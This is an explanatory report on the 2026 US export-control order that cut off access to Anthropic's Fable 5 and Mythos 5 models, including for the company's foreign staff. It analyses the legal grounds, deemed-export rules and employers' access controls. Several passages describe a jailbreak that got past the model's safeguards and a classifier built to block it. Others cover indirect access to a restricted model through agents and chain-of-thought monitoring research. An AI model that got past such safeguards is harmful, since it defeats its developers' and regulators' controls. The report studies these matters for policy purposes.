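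The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time. It required an "individually-validated license", which BIS grants on a specific application, for any export of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement expressly covered any "deemed export or deemed re-export". *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say why the restrictions were necessary.

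Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, Americans included, because it had 90 minutes to comply and no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The part of the order that Bloomberg quotes does not require Anthropic to switch the models off. The company's other models stayed available, as it announced that night in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

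On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. It also exempted "Anthropic's foreign national employees", as quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place, so for four days Anthropic's foreign employees could use Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the version designed for the public. The most likely explanation is that the government wanted organisations that defend critical infrastructure to have Mythos 5 again, and Anthropic needed its staff to run the service.

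On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, again mentioning deemed exports by name, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. For the company's foreign employees, the legal position changed as follows:

| Period | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | No licence | No licence |
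| 12 to 26 June | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| 26 to 30 June | No licence | Licence needed |
| From 30 June | No licence | No licence |

The withdrawal came with conditions. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters reported that, according to the letter, Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models and to inform it of malicious activity. DW also reports a commitment to detect and address security risks proactively. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic did not keep its commitments. None of the reported commitments concerns foreign staff, but these employees could lose access again over, for example, a dispute about how quickly the company had reported a hacking attempt.

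### Who lost access inside Anthropic

Anthropic said on 12 June that the order covered its foreign employees, and Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* confirms that the company cut off their access. The number affected is not public. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* says only that many of the company's employees are foreign nationals.

Because the letter applied to every country, the company only had to decide who was a foreign person, not work out anyone's most recent citizenship. Of the four researchers described earlier, the order would have covered the Chinese citizen on an H-1B, the Canadian and the holder of the Hong Kong passport, but not the Chinese citizen with a green card.

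Press coverage did not always make this distinction. Andrej Karpathy, one of Anthropic's best-known researchers, holds a green card and was outside the order, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out*, but a rumour spread that he had lost access to the company's models for not being American. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, named Karpathy and two other prominent employees born abroad, co-founder Chris Olah and the philosopher Amanda Askell. Reuters could not determine their citizenship, and being born abroad does not establish that the order applied to them.

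NDTV, summarising a New York Times report, says that managers' explanations of the order to employees changed several times. Some staff first heard that foreign companies could gain access to the models, and others later heard that someone had discovered a serious vulnerability. "Does anyone know what to believe?" one employee asked. Nearly a week after the order, many still did not know the reason for it.

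Some safety work on the models continued. Before the controls ended, Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report, tested whether other models could do the same things, and trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Somebody at Anthropic presumably had to run Fable 5 to measure how often the new classifier worked. It seems likely that employees who were US persons did this and that their foreign colleagues could help only with tasks that didn't require access to the model.

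Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that a control that covered foreign employees might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. That may well have happened, but nobody appears to have published a list of delayed projects or said whether Anthropic applied for licences for particular people. Some of the disruption had nothing to do with nationality. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic sent its head of safeguards, the leader of the team that evaluates models for risks, and a senior security researcher to Washington to negotiate.

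There also seems to be no public account of how Anthropic sorted its staff. This was easier than sorting its customers, because an employer has to check that each worker may work in the United States and keeps paperwork on those it sponsors for visas. These records have some gaps. For example, an employee who received a green card or asylum after being hired might not have told the company, and would have had to prove the change before getting access back.

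The order named the models but not research about them, so as worded it still let a foreign researcher read an existing evaluation report on Mythos 5 or keep using an older model such as Opus 4.8. The wording is less clear on whether an American colleague could have entered a prompt for the researcher and passed on the answer. A company facing criminal penalties had good reason to avoid anything that looked like indirect access.

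Before the letter, administration officials had floated barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry pushback kept the idea out of an executive order on AI signed on 2 June, according to a report by The Information cited by Just Security. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026) also relays The Information's account that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere.

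These reports are second-hand, but they make it plausible that Lutnick meant the order to cover Anthropic's staff. Officials may also not have given the staff much thought. The quoted parts of the 12 June letter do not mention employees. "Foreign person" and "deemed export" are standard terms in the EAR, and an official who used them to cut off foreign customers would automatically have covered the company's own foreign researchers too.

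### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the order. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, that it made a "cyber weapon" operable, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who also blamed the company's response to the vulnerability. The official who spoke to Axios said instead that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems.

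Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and exposed only minor flaws. It later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including some of its own older and smaller ones, could write the same exploit demonstration. Kimi is a Chinese model, so if it can do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report, keeping Fable 5 from foreigners would not have denied China that capability.

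Anthropic ran these tests itself, and they don't fully address the government's concern. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Officials could reasonably worry that a technique that got past the safeguards once could be developed to unlock more of the model's capabilities. Anthropic accepts that no developer can make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, but argues that if every developer had to recall a model over a narrow jailbreak, new releases would stop across the industry. The government did not restrict OpenAI's or Google's models, though Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the Financial Times that they were probably capable of similar things.

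Whatever its merits for the public, this argument does little to justify restricting Anthropic's staff. The stated fear was that outsiders would bypass Fable's safeguards. Employees who test Mythos 5 already work with fewer safeguards, and the company knows who they are. That access could make them a greater risk, since a spy on the safety team would not need a jailbreak. But Sacks made a different argument, and this one would have applied just as much before Amazon's report.

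The order also affected some outside testers. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, would have needed a licence to continue because it is a foreign body. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises limits on foreign access partly because they shut out safety institutes and allies, which weakens the evidence about what the models can do.

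### The two legal grounds

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a named item or transaction. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Lutnick cited two authorities for this letter, and the law firm Mayer Brown examines both in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. An AI model that can hack better than most human experts fits that description fairly well. The section isn't limited to particular countries, so it suits a worldwide requirement. However, it applies to technologies that an interagency process has identified, and it is unclear whether one had identified models like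 Fable 5.

The government would also have to show that the models meet the legal definition of technology, which requires them to be necessary for some item. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not name such an item. It adds that Commerce had previously claimed control over model weights but never over a model itself. The difference matters because weights are a file that someone can receive, whereas "the model" could mean the file, the running service or both.

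The second authority, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries. These include China, Russia and Venezuela. The recipient does not have to be in one of these countries. BIS could, for example, stop a sale to a distributor in Dubai that it suspected of supplying Chinese military intelligence.

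This provision is much weaker support for a rule covering every foreigner in the world. A Canadian safety researcher in San Francisco is not a military-intelligence user, and Lutnick did not explain how letting that person use Fable 5 would give such a user access to the model. Harvard Law Review notes that the letter also did not identify any military-intelligence purpose that the models would serve. A requirement that covers all foreign persons until further notice is also an odd use of a power over "specific" exports.

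The government could answer that anyone with an internet connection can open an account, so any foreign customer might be working for Chinese military intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the concern about military intelligence has a factual basis, given what the models can reportedly do, though it calls the order's worldwide scope unprecedented. The government's argument has some force for anonymous customers but very little for employees whose names, careers and visa records the company already holds. Restricting access by nationality also does little to prevent diversion, because an American customer can pass on a model's answers as easily as a Canadian one.

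A narrower order, limited to nationals of the countries that section 744.22 covers, would have been easier to defend. It would have exempted Anthropic's Canadian and British staff but applied to its Chinese staff on work visas. BIS would still have needed some reason to think that these Chinese employees might pass the model to military intelligence.

Harvard Law Review suggests another defence for Anthropic, based on the rule that published technology and software fall outside the EAR. The company might argue that it had already published Fable 5, since hundreds of millions of people could use it. This seems doubtful because the public could get answers from the model but never its weights or code. The defence is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument that its users never receive the model.

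Other laws would not obviously have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act cover many kinds of transactions, and the Treasury already uses them to stop companies from providing some cloud services to Russia. But Congress has barred the Treasury from using them against "informational materials", which could well include a chatbot's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

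### Whether using a hosted model is a release

Even if the models were controlled technology, Commerce could stop foreigners in the United States from using them only if that use counted as a release. A person who uses Fable 5 sends a prompt and gets text back, while the weights, architecture and source code stay on the server.

Mayer Brown notes that BIS, in its cloud-computing opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, consistently treated such remote access as neither an export nor a deemed export if the user received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026, and companies across the industry relied on them. The House of Representatives seems to have read the law the same way, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give BIS authority over remote access.

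The exclusion for object code supports the same conclusion. The EAR let a company give object code to a foreign person in the United States, even though an engineer with enough effort can reconstruct something like the original source code from it. Harvard Law Review argues that if this possibility does not make the transfer a release, neither should the chance of learning about a model from its answers.

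Commerce's best response is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities without anyone copying the weights. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models, so it can hardly say that nothing valuable leaves its servers.

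The comparison with object code is weaker here than Harvard Law Review acknowledges, because distillation can transfer a broad set of abilities rather than the workings of one program. But distillation requires a massive number of queries, so this risk may justify controls on mass querying or on customers who appear to be training a rival model. It is a poor reason to treat one conversation as a release, and an even weaker reason to stop a company's own safety tester from asking the model questions.

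Rozenshtein also suggests that some of a model's answers may themselves be technology. If Fable 5 explains how to develop controlled hacking software, the explanation has plainly been released to the user who reads it. The same issue arose in the cyber evaluation discussed earlier, and Just Security says it has to be judged one transaction at a time.

Most answers contain no such material. To justify cutting off all foreign access on this basis, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about that. The letter also named the models but no particular outputs. The argument is weaker still for employees, because without a special order, licence exception ACE would normally let Anthropic show its foreign staff in the United States an explanation of how to build an exploit.

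*Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) treats the legal question as open. Reddie, a public-policy researcher at Berkeley, notes that letting someone use a powerful model can resemble giving them technical knowledge, even though the technology itself stays where it is. That is a serious reason for Congress to change the law, but as a reading of the existing regulations it conflicts with the cloud opinions and the ordinary meaning of "reveals", and Commerce would probably have had the weaker argument in court.

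### Employees who handle the weights

Suppose two of Anthropic's safety researchers are Chinese citizens on H-1B visas. One tests Mythos 5 by sending it prompts through an internal chat window. The other loads the model's weights onto a cluster of machines to record and study what happens inside the model as it answers.

The first researcher is in much the same position as a customer. The cloud opinions apply, and only the model's answers could contain controlled technology. The risk that they do is higher than for a customer, because internal models are often more capable and less restricted than public ones, and because safety testers look for dangerous answers.

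The cloud opinions don't help the second researcher, because BIS assumed in them that the user receives no technology. This researcher works directly with the weights, which Rozenshtein regards as the controlled item. Harvard Law Review argues that prompting is not a release, but it excludes employees who use the weights from that argument. Whether opening a file of numbers "reveals" anything is still arguable, but the government has a far stronger case here than against someone who only uses a chat window.

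Many researchers fall somewhere between the two. Some run experiments through an internal tool that returns measurements of the model's activity but doesn't let them copy the weights, so they learn more about the model than a customer could. BIS has no published position on this kind of access. A company could reasonably argue that the measurements are research data about a model and therefore EAR99, but it can't tell whether an order that covers "the model" also covers the measurements.

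The 26 June letter made the rules less consistent for the second researcher. It allowed access to Mythos 5 but not Fable 5, although the two share an underlying model. Anyone permitted to open the weights of Mythos 5 could presumably see much the same numbers as in the weights of Fable 5, which they still needed a licence to open.

A control limited to weights would have been the easiest to defend in law, but it would not have affected ordinary customers, who never receive the weights. Among the people using the models in the United States, it would have applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. The government therefore had a stronger legal case for restricting these employees, who had no part in the jailbreak, than for restricting the anonymous users it was worried about.

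### Kessler's testimony and the Legion lawsuit

Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing in July. Kessler said the letter did not go through an interagency review and did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). The other departments that review licence applications do not have to approve an "is informed" letter. More departments would therefore normally review an application to show one Chinese researcher a pathogen protocol than an order covering every foreign employee of the company.

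Kessler would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that was the job of another part of the department, CAISI. Yet people close to the matter had told the Financial Times that agencies within the same department tested Fable 5 and approved it for launch only days before its release. Amazon's report may have changed their assessment, but outsiders cannot tell without a published evaluation.

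Members of both parties were uneasy. Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat, objected to ad hoc enforcement, and Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the agency's policies before funding more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on frontier models but doubted that more regulation meant more security. For now, he pointed to the June executive order, which invites companies to voluntarily give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. But he added that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's dissemination if they don't take part.

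Only one lawsuit is known to have challenged the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company that built its legal software on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It asked a federal court in Washington to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement (The Next Web, 2026). According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Legion relies on its contractual right to use the model and argues that the government exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. It also argues that the model and its outputs are protected informational materials.

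The government withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, and the court does not appear to have ruled on these claims by early December 2026. A judge may decide that the withdrawal left nothing to rule on. Legion could answer that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the requirement, and that an order lasting 18 days will always end before a court can review it. Even if Legion won, Anthropic's foreign staff might gain little. Legion is a customer, so the court could hold that prompting a hosted model is not an export without deciding anything about an employee who works with the weights.

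### How quickly a requirement can appear

Anthropic had 90 minutes to prepare for the June 2026 order, compared with the roughly four months companies had for the published rule on model weights in 2025. The letter was also private until Bloomberg published it on 16 June, so for four days other AI companies had to work out from Anthropic's statement and press reports whether their own foreign researchers might be affected next.

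If Anthropic had applied for licences on the night of the order and BIS had taken 62 days, its average for 2025, the company's foreign staff would have received them in mid-August, about six weeks after the requirement ended. Talks between the company and senior officials restored their access much sooner. A smaller company without the same influence in Washington might have had to wait for the licences.

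If the government applied the same rule to every developer, companies could still build frontier models legally with licences from BIS. But a company that had to take most of a research team off its newest model for two months would have trouble continuing to develop it. Semafor went too far in arguing that such a rule might make building frontier models illegal because so many foreigners work on them.

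The withdrawal covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Just Security warns that the government could do the same to any company's future models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could act more predictably by defining the capabilities of concern and publishing a control in the temporary 0Y521 series, so that every developer would know which models it covered. Some officials seem content with the existing tools. In October, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told The Information that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

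## How AI companies decide who sees unpublished safety research

An AI company may keep a research result within one team because a competitor would want it, or because it could help someone do serious harm. These limits depend on what a person is working on. A company can also limit access by nationality or immigration status, usually to avoid an unlicensed export, but federal discrimination law restricts how it does so. OpenAI has advertised safety jobs that nobody on a work visa can hold. OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted access to unpublished findings about cryptography, but neither mentioned nationality in that case.

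### Safety jobs open only to US persons

OpenAI's Preparedness team tests whether new models could contribute to a catastrophe. *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, a job advertisement for the team that has since closed, limited the role to "U.S. persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. OpenAI said the role "may require access" to technology or data controlled under the EAR or the ITAR. It set the same condition in *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)*, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

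The condition fits the licensing rules fairly well. The researcher would design tests of how well a model answers questions about such weapons, including the datasets and grading rubrics. Whoever grades an answer about producing a listed pathogen has to know the correct answer, and unpublished production steps are the only safety material classified earlier that needs a licence even when shared with an employee. Most pathogen controls also apply to every country, which would explain why OpenAI excluded a Canadian on a work visa as well as a Chinese citizen.

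The job also included cyber evaluations, for which the condition was stricter than the EAR normally require. Licence exception ACE usually allows a company to show its foreign staff in the United States how an exploit works.

OpenAI does not set this condition for every safety job that involves dangerous subjects. Its listing for *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, who will build safeguards against the use of its models for hacking and test them against new exploits, has no citizenship or export-control wording. Neither does its listing for *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist*, although the specialist will lead attempts to get dangerous biological help out of the models and handle sensitive biological information.

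The biology case is harder to explain, because a specialist who studies how a model might help someone design or fix a laboratory protocol could easily come across material as sensitive as anything in an evaluation dataset. OpenAI may expect this person to judge answers from their own expertise, without opening the company's stored protocols, or the two teams may have written their advertisements differently. The missing wording also doesn't prove that a new hire would have full access, since the company can restrict a file after the person starts work.

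OpenAI advertises alignment and interpretability jobs in which it expects researchers to publish. The job in *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability* is to study whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. OpenAI wants this researcher to produce "externally publishable research" when the results advance the science of alignment. In *Researcher, Interpretability* (2026), the company seeks someone to "develop and publish" techniques. Neither job has an export-control condition, and neither seems to need one, because unpublished methods of this kind are normally EAR99 and results that researchers are free to publish fall outside the EAR.

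The same job can involve both publishable and confidential work. An alignment researcher at OpenAI may also develop monitoring for the company's largest training runs, and much of what they learn from it could stay private. The export rules are unlikely to restrict those results, so a Chinese national's access to them would depend on OpenAI's own secrecy rules.

Judging by these advertisements, OpenAI uses immigration status to restrict access to some biological evaluation work more tightly than to interpretability or alignment work. The Preparedness team restricted one job that includes cyber work but advertised another with no restriction.

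### Access lists, logs and background checks

OpenAI's advertisement for a *Senior Manager, Export Controls* gives more detail than a typical job advertisement about how the company controls its files internally. The manager will decide how the company classifies controlled technology, software and research environments, and will run separate computing environments for controlled work. The manager will also turn the rules into access boundaries, logs and a procedure for exceptions. Another duty is running the company's technology control plans, which includes briefing staff and tracking whether they have acknowledged the rules.

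OpenAI wants the manager to measure both how quickly people get access and how well the access limits work. Slow approvals are risky because a researcher who waits three weeks for permission may ask a colleague to send the file instead.

The subjects OpenAI lists for this programme are advanced computing, semiconductors, software, hardware, manufacturing and partnerships with other technology companies, but not safety research. This roughly fits the control list, which has many entries for chips and now has none for AI models. The reference to research environments is broad enough to include a biology evaluation, but the manager probably works mostly on hardware.

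Logs are particularly useful under the deemed-export rule because BIS takes the view that a foreign person who could open a file but has not done so has not received its contents. If a company finds that it mistakenly gave 40 people permission to open a controlled folder, it can use a reliable log to show that only two of them opened it. Without one, it may have to treat all 40 cases as possible violations.

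OpenAI includes the same notice in its job advertisements for alignment and biology roles. Under the notice, OpenAI checks applicants' backgrounds as the law allows, and staff must keep non-public information confidential and return the company's equipment and data when they leave. These terms apply regardless of nationality, and passing a background check does not remove the need for an export licence.

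Classified government work has stricter rules. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a staff member who verifies security clearances, processes nominations for access, handles visit requests and briefs people when they join or leave a programme. The government normally grants clearances only to US citizens, so a Chinese citizen with a green card could take the restricted biology job but would not normally be able to join a classified programme.

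An access list for documents can fail if people can reach the same material through software. After the June 2026 order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that foreign employees might use a restricted model indirectly, through a coding tool or an automated agent that passes their prompts to it. The firm suggested that companies check which model each tool falls back on and keep records of when they cut off access. For the same reason, an AI assistant that searches company files should have access only to the files its user may open.

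### The cryptography findings of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement about results they were withholding. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered flaws in some of the encryption used online. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so a software update cannot simply remove them. The companies reported the flaws to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They then restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

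The statement does not mention nationality or immigration status, how many people still have access, or how the companies chose them. As described, the limit depends on the subject of the research. It is not public whether either company's list includes a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

The export rules would not necessarily bar a Chinese employee from seeing unpublished safety research. Even if the findings are technology under ECCN 5E002, licence exception ENC lets a company share them with its own foreign employees for internal use. The companies may have decided to exclude foreign staff anyway, or the government may have asked them to, but nothing in the statement suggests either.

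Anthropic and OpenAI distinguish these findings from Anthropic's recent papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main replacements for today's vulnerable encryption systems. Both sets of results concern strengths and weaknesses in encryption, and both involved unreleased models. But Anthropic has published the lattice papers, so a Chinese researcher can read them in San Francisco or Beijing without a nationality check.

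The companies are also adding safeguards to stop their internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Without these safeguards, an employee who isn't allowed to read a report might ask a strong enough model to find the same weakness again. For research that a model produced, controlling who can use the model, and for what, may matter more than controlling who can read the report.

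### Whom discrimination law protects

A company that wants to sort its staff by citizenship has to consider section 1324b of title 8 of the U.S. Code, the part of the Immigration and Nationality Act that deals with discrimination by employers. The provision applies to employers with at least four employees and covers hiring, firing, and recruiting for a fee. It prohibits discrimination based on citizenship status and national origin, and protects different groups of people from each.

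Only a "protected individual" can complain of citizenship-status discrimination. The term covers US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and most permanent residents, but not people on H-1B or student visas. An employer therefore doesn't break this part of the law by turning down an engineer for being on an H-1B, but it probably does by turning down a refugee for not being a citizen.

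Permanent residents lose this protection if they don't apply for citizenship within six months of first becoming eligible, which is generally five years after they get a green card. Those who apply in time can still lose it if they are no longer actively pursuing the application and two years have passed without a decision, not counting the government's processing time. These conditions suggest that Congress mainly wanted to protect people who had settled in the country and intended to become citizens. That would also explain why it left out visa holders, whose stay is in principle temporary.

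The deadline could matter to Chinese researchers in particular. China does not recognise dual nationality, so a Chinese citizen with a green card has to give up Chinese citizenship to become American, and some may prefer to wait. Someone who misses the deadline can still read controlled technology without a licence, but is no longer protected if an employer hires only citizens.

| Status | Exempt from the deemed-export rule? | Protected against citizenship-status discrimination? |
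|---|---|---|
| US citizen | Yes | Yes |
| Green-card holder who has not passed the deadline to apply for citizenship | Yes | Yes |
| Green-card holder who missed the deadline | Yes | No |
| Refugee or person granted asylum | Yes | Yes |
| Asylum applicant still waiting for a decision | No | No |
| Worker on an H-1B or student visa | No | No |

Protection against national-origin discrimination is wider. It covers everyone authorised to work, including visa holders, and prohibits unequal treatment based on birthplace, ancestry or accent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Types Of Discrimination*. Claims against employers with 15 or more staff, which include every large AI company, go to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

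A company worried about China probably takes less legal risk by refusing to hire anyone on a work visa for a certain job than by refusing only Chinese citizens on work visas. Section 1324b largely allows employers to reject applicants because they are on a work visa. Refusing only Chinese citizens would exclude far fewer people and better match the company's stated concern, but it comes much closer to national-origin discrimination.

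The export rules do not restrict what Chinese-born Americans or Chinese citizens with green cards see inside the United States, so a company that kept them off a project because of where they were born could not use the rules as a defence.

Section 1324b applies less clearly after someone is hired, because deciding which employees may open a folder is neither hiring nor firing. A judge who finds a violation can order an employer to lift restrictions on a worker's assignments, but the ban does not mention assignments. Title VII does cover working conditions, so the main legal risk of an internal access list is that it sorts people by national origin. A seminar visitor is not applying for a job, so a company has much more freedom to ask about the visitor's citizenship or keep them out of a room.

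### The Justice Department's advice to employers

Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. The U.S. Department of Justice's position is that the EAR are not such a regulation, because neither the EAR nor the ITAR contain hiring requirements. The department issued a fact sheet for employers in April 2023 and has since revised it as *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024).

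The department therefore advises employers not to use the EAR or the ITAR as a reason to limit jobs to people with a particular citizenship or immigration status, and not to tell applicants that the rules require a particular status. OpenAI's biology job advertisements seem to conflict with this advice. The company cites both sets of regulations and then says the job is "therefore" limited to US persons.

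That does not make the advertisements illegal. OpenAI accepts refugees and people with asylum, whom employers often forget, and almost everyone protected against citizenship-status discrimination is a US person. The people it turns away are mostly visa holders, who cannot claim that kind of discrimination. The department advises against more than the Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits, perhaps because an employer that sorts applicants by status can easily exclude people the act protects. The fact sheet covers only that act, so a rejected visa holder might still have a claim under another federal, state or local law.

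The rest of the advice concerns paperwork. Every new employee in the United States completes Form I-9, which shows that they may legally work. Workers choose which documents to present from an official list, and many choose ones that do not reveal their citizenship. An export check serves a different purpose and requires that information. An employer that combines the two may demand a green card or passport from someone entitled to show something else.

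### General Motors and SpaceX

General Motors made this mistake, according to the Justice Department, which announced a settlement with the company on the day it released the fact sheet. *Justice Department Secures Agreement with General Motors* reports that investigators concluded the company had combined its export check with its check on permission to work from at least July 2019 to May 2021, and so had asked new employees who were not citizens for documents they did not have to provide. Until at least September 2021, it had also required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before they could start.

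The passport demand served no purpose under the export rules, because General Motors had no reason to ask about nationality once it had seen a green card. The demand could also have shut out people with expired passports they could not easily renew.

General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 but denied breaking the law. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* required it to name one employee to answer questions about Form I-9 and another for questions about export checks. It also had to store the documents for each separately, even if a worker had shown the same card for both, and explain the legal basis whenever it asked about citizenship for export reasons. These terms are more specific than the fact sheet, and an AI company could adopt them unchanged.

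The U.S. Department of Justice alleged in *Justice Department Sues SpaceX for Discriminating Against Asylees and Refugees in Hiring* that, from at least September 2018 to May 2022, SpaceX discouraged refugees and people with asylum from applying for jobs and refused to consider them. SpaceX had said in job postings and public statements that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The department replied that refugees and people with asylum have the same access to controlled technology as those two groups. It also noted that the company's vacancies included jobs for cooks, baristas and dishwashers.

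SpaceX never had to answer the allegations at a hearing. It persuaded a federal court in Texas to halt the case by arguing that the system of administrative judges who hear such complaints was likely unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025). After the change of administration, the Justice Department asked to drop its complaint. The judge dismissed it "with prejudice" on 24 February 2025, so the department cannot bring it again, according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants*.

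The dismissal settles very little for other employers. No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated or whether it had misread the export rules, and the department did not withdraw its fact sheet. But another company facing a similar complaint could make the same constitutional argument, which stopped the case for more than a year. Even a government victory would not have helped researchers on H-1B visas, because the suit concerned only refugees and people granted asylum.

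The possible fines also give employers a reason to be too restrictive. For a first order, section 1324b sets a penalty of $250 to $2,000, before adjustments for inflation, for each person an employer discriminates against. A judge may also order back pay, starting no earlier than two years before the charge was filed. A single export violation can cost more than $374,000. An employer that thinks only about fines would rather reject several eligible refugees than show one controlled file to the wrong person. Checking status properly avoids both penalties and costs much less than either.

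### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Since 2025, the federal agencies have focused on employers that prefer foreign workers. In November 2025 the EEOC issued a one-page fact sheet titled "Discrimination Against American Workers is Against the Law". Epstein Becker Green's *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination* reports that the commission also removed a section on citizenship discrimination from its guidance page. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced a settlement with an IT staffing firm over advertisements that the department said favoured H-1B holders, according to Ogletree Deakins' *Justice Department Targets Visa Preference in Job Ads*.

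An AI company that limits a job to US persons probably runs little risk of attracting the agencies' attention, because these campaigns target the opposite practice. A Chinese researcher on a visa, who already had limited protection, has less reason to expect the agencies' help. The law has not changed, though, and Title VII still protects that researcher from discrimination based on national origin.

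The Justice Department also still enforces the rules on export checks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026* lists a letter of 23 March 2026 to a manufacturing and distribution company in Miami whose descriptions of who counts as a US person were incomplete. The company agreed to correct them and train its staff. In January, a Florida staffing company agreed to train its staff with the export-control fact sheet, so the department still treats that document as current. In May, a property manager in Virginia paid an employee $30,000 in back pay after refusing to accept his proof of asylum. These cases are small, but they suggest that employers still risk enforcement if they make mistakes about green-card holders, refugees and people with asylum.

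### A lawful procedure, step by step

Law firms differ on whether employers should first check a worker's status or classify the technology. Reed Smith's *U.S. export control requirements* (2023) tells employers to determine whether a potential employee is a foreign person, and then to assess whether the job involves controlled technology. Upadhyay starts with classifying the technology. That order fits the Justice Department's advice better, because the department wants employers to check the status only of workers whose jobs involve controlled items. An employer can't identify those workers until it has classified the material.

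Suppose the company in the earlier examples is setting up a new biological evaluation with a team of ten. Before it advertises any of the jobs, the project lead and an export specialist review the planned material. The scores, the list of topics and the code that runs the tests are EAR99. A set of expert protocols includes unpublished steps specific to producing listed pathogens, and those steps fall under ECCN 1E001. The company puts the protocols in a separate folder and records why it classified them this way.

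The company then works out who needs access to the folder. The lead and two graders do, because they compare the model's answers with the protocols. The other seven run the tests, analyse the scores or write the report without needing to see a protocol. The company denies all seven access, including the US citizens, so it has no export-related reason to ask about their status.

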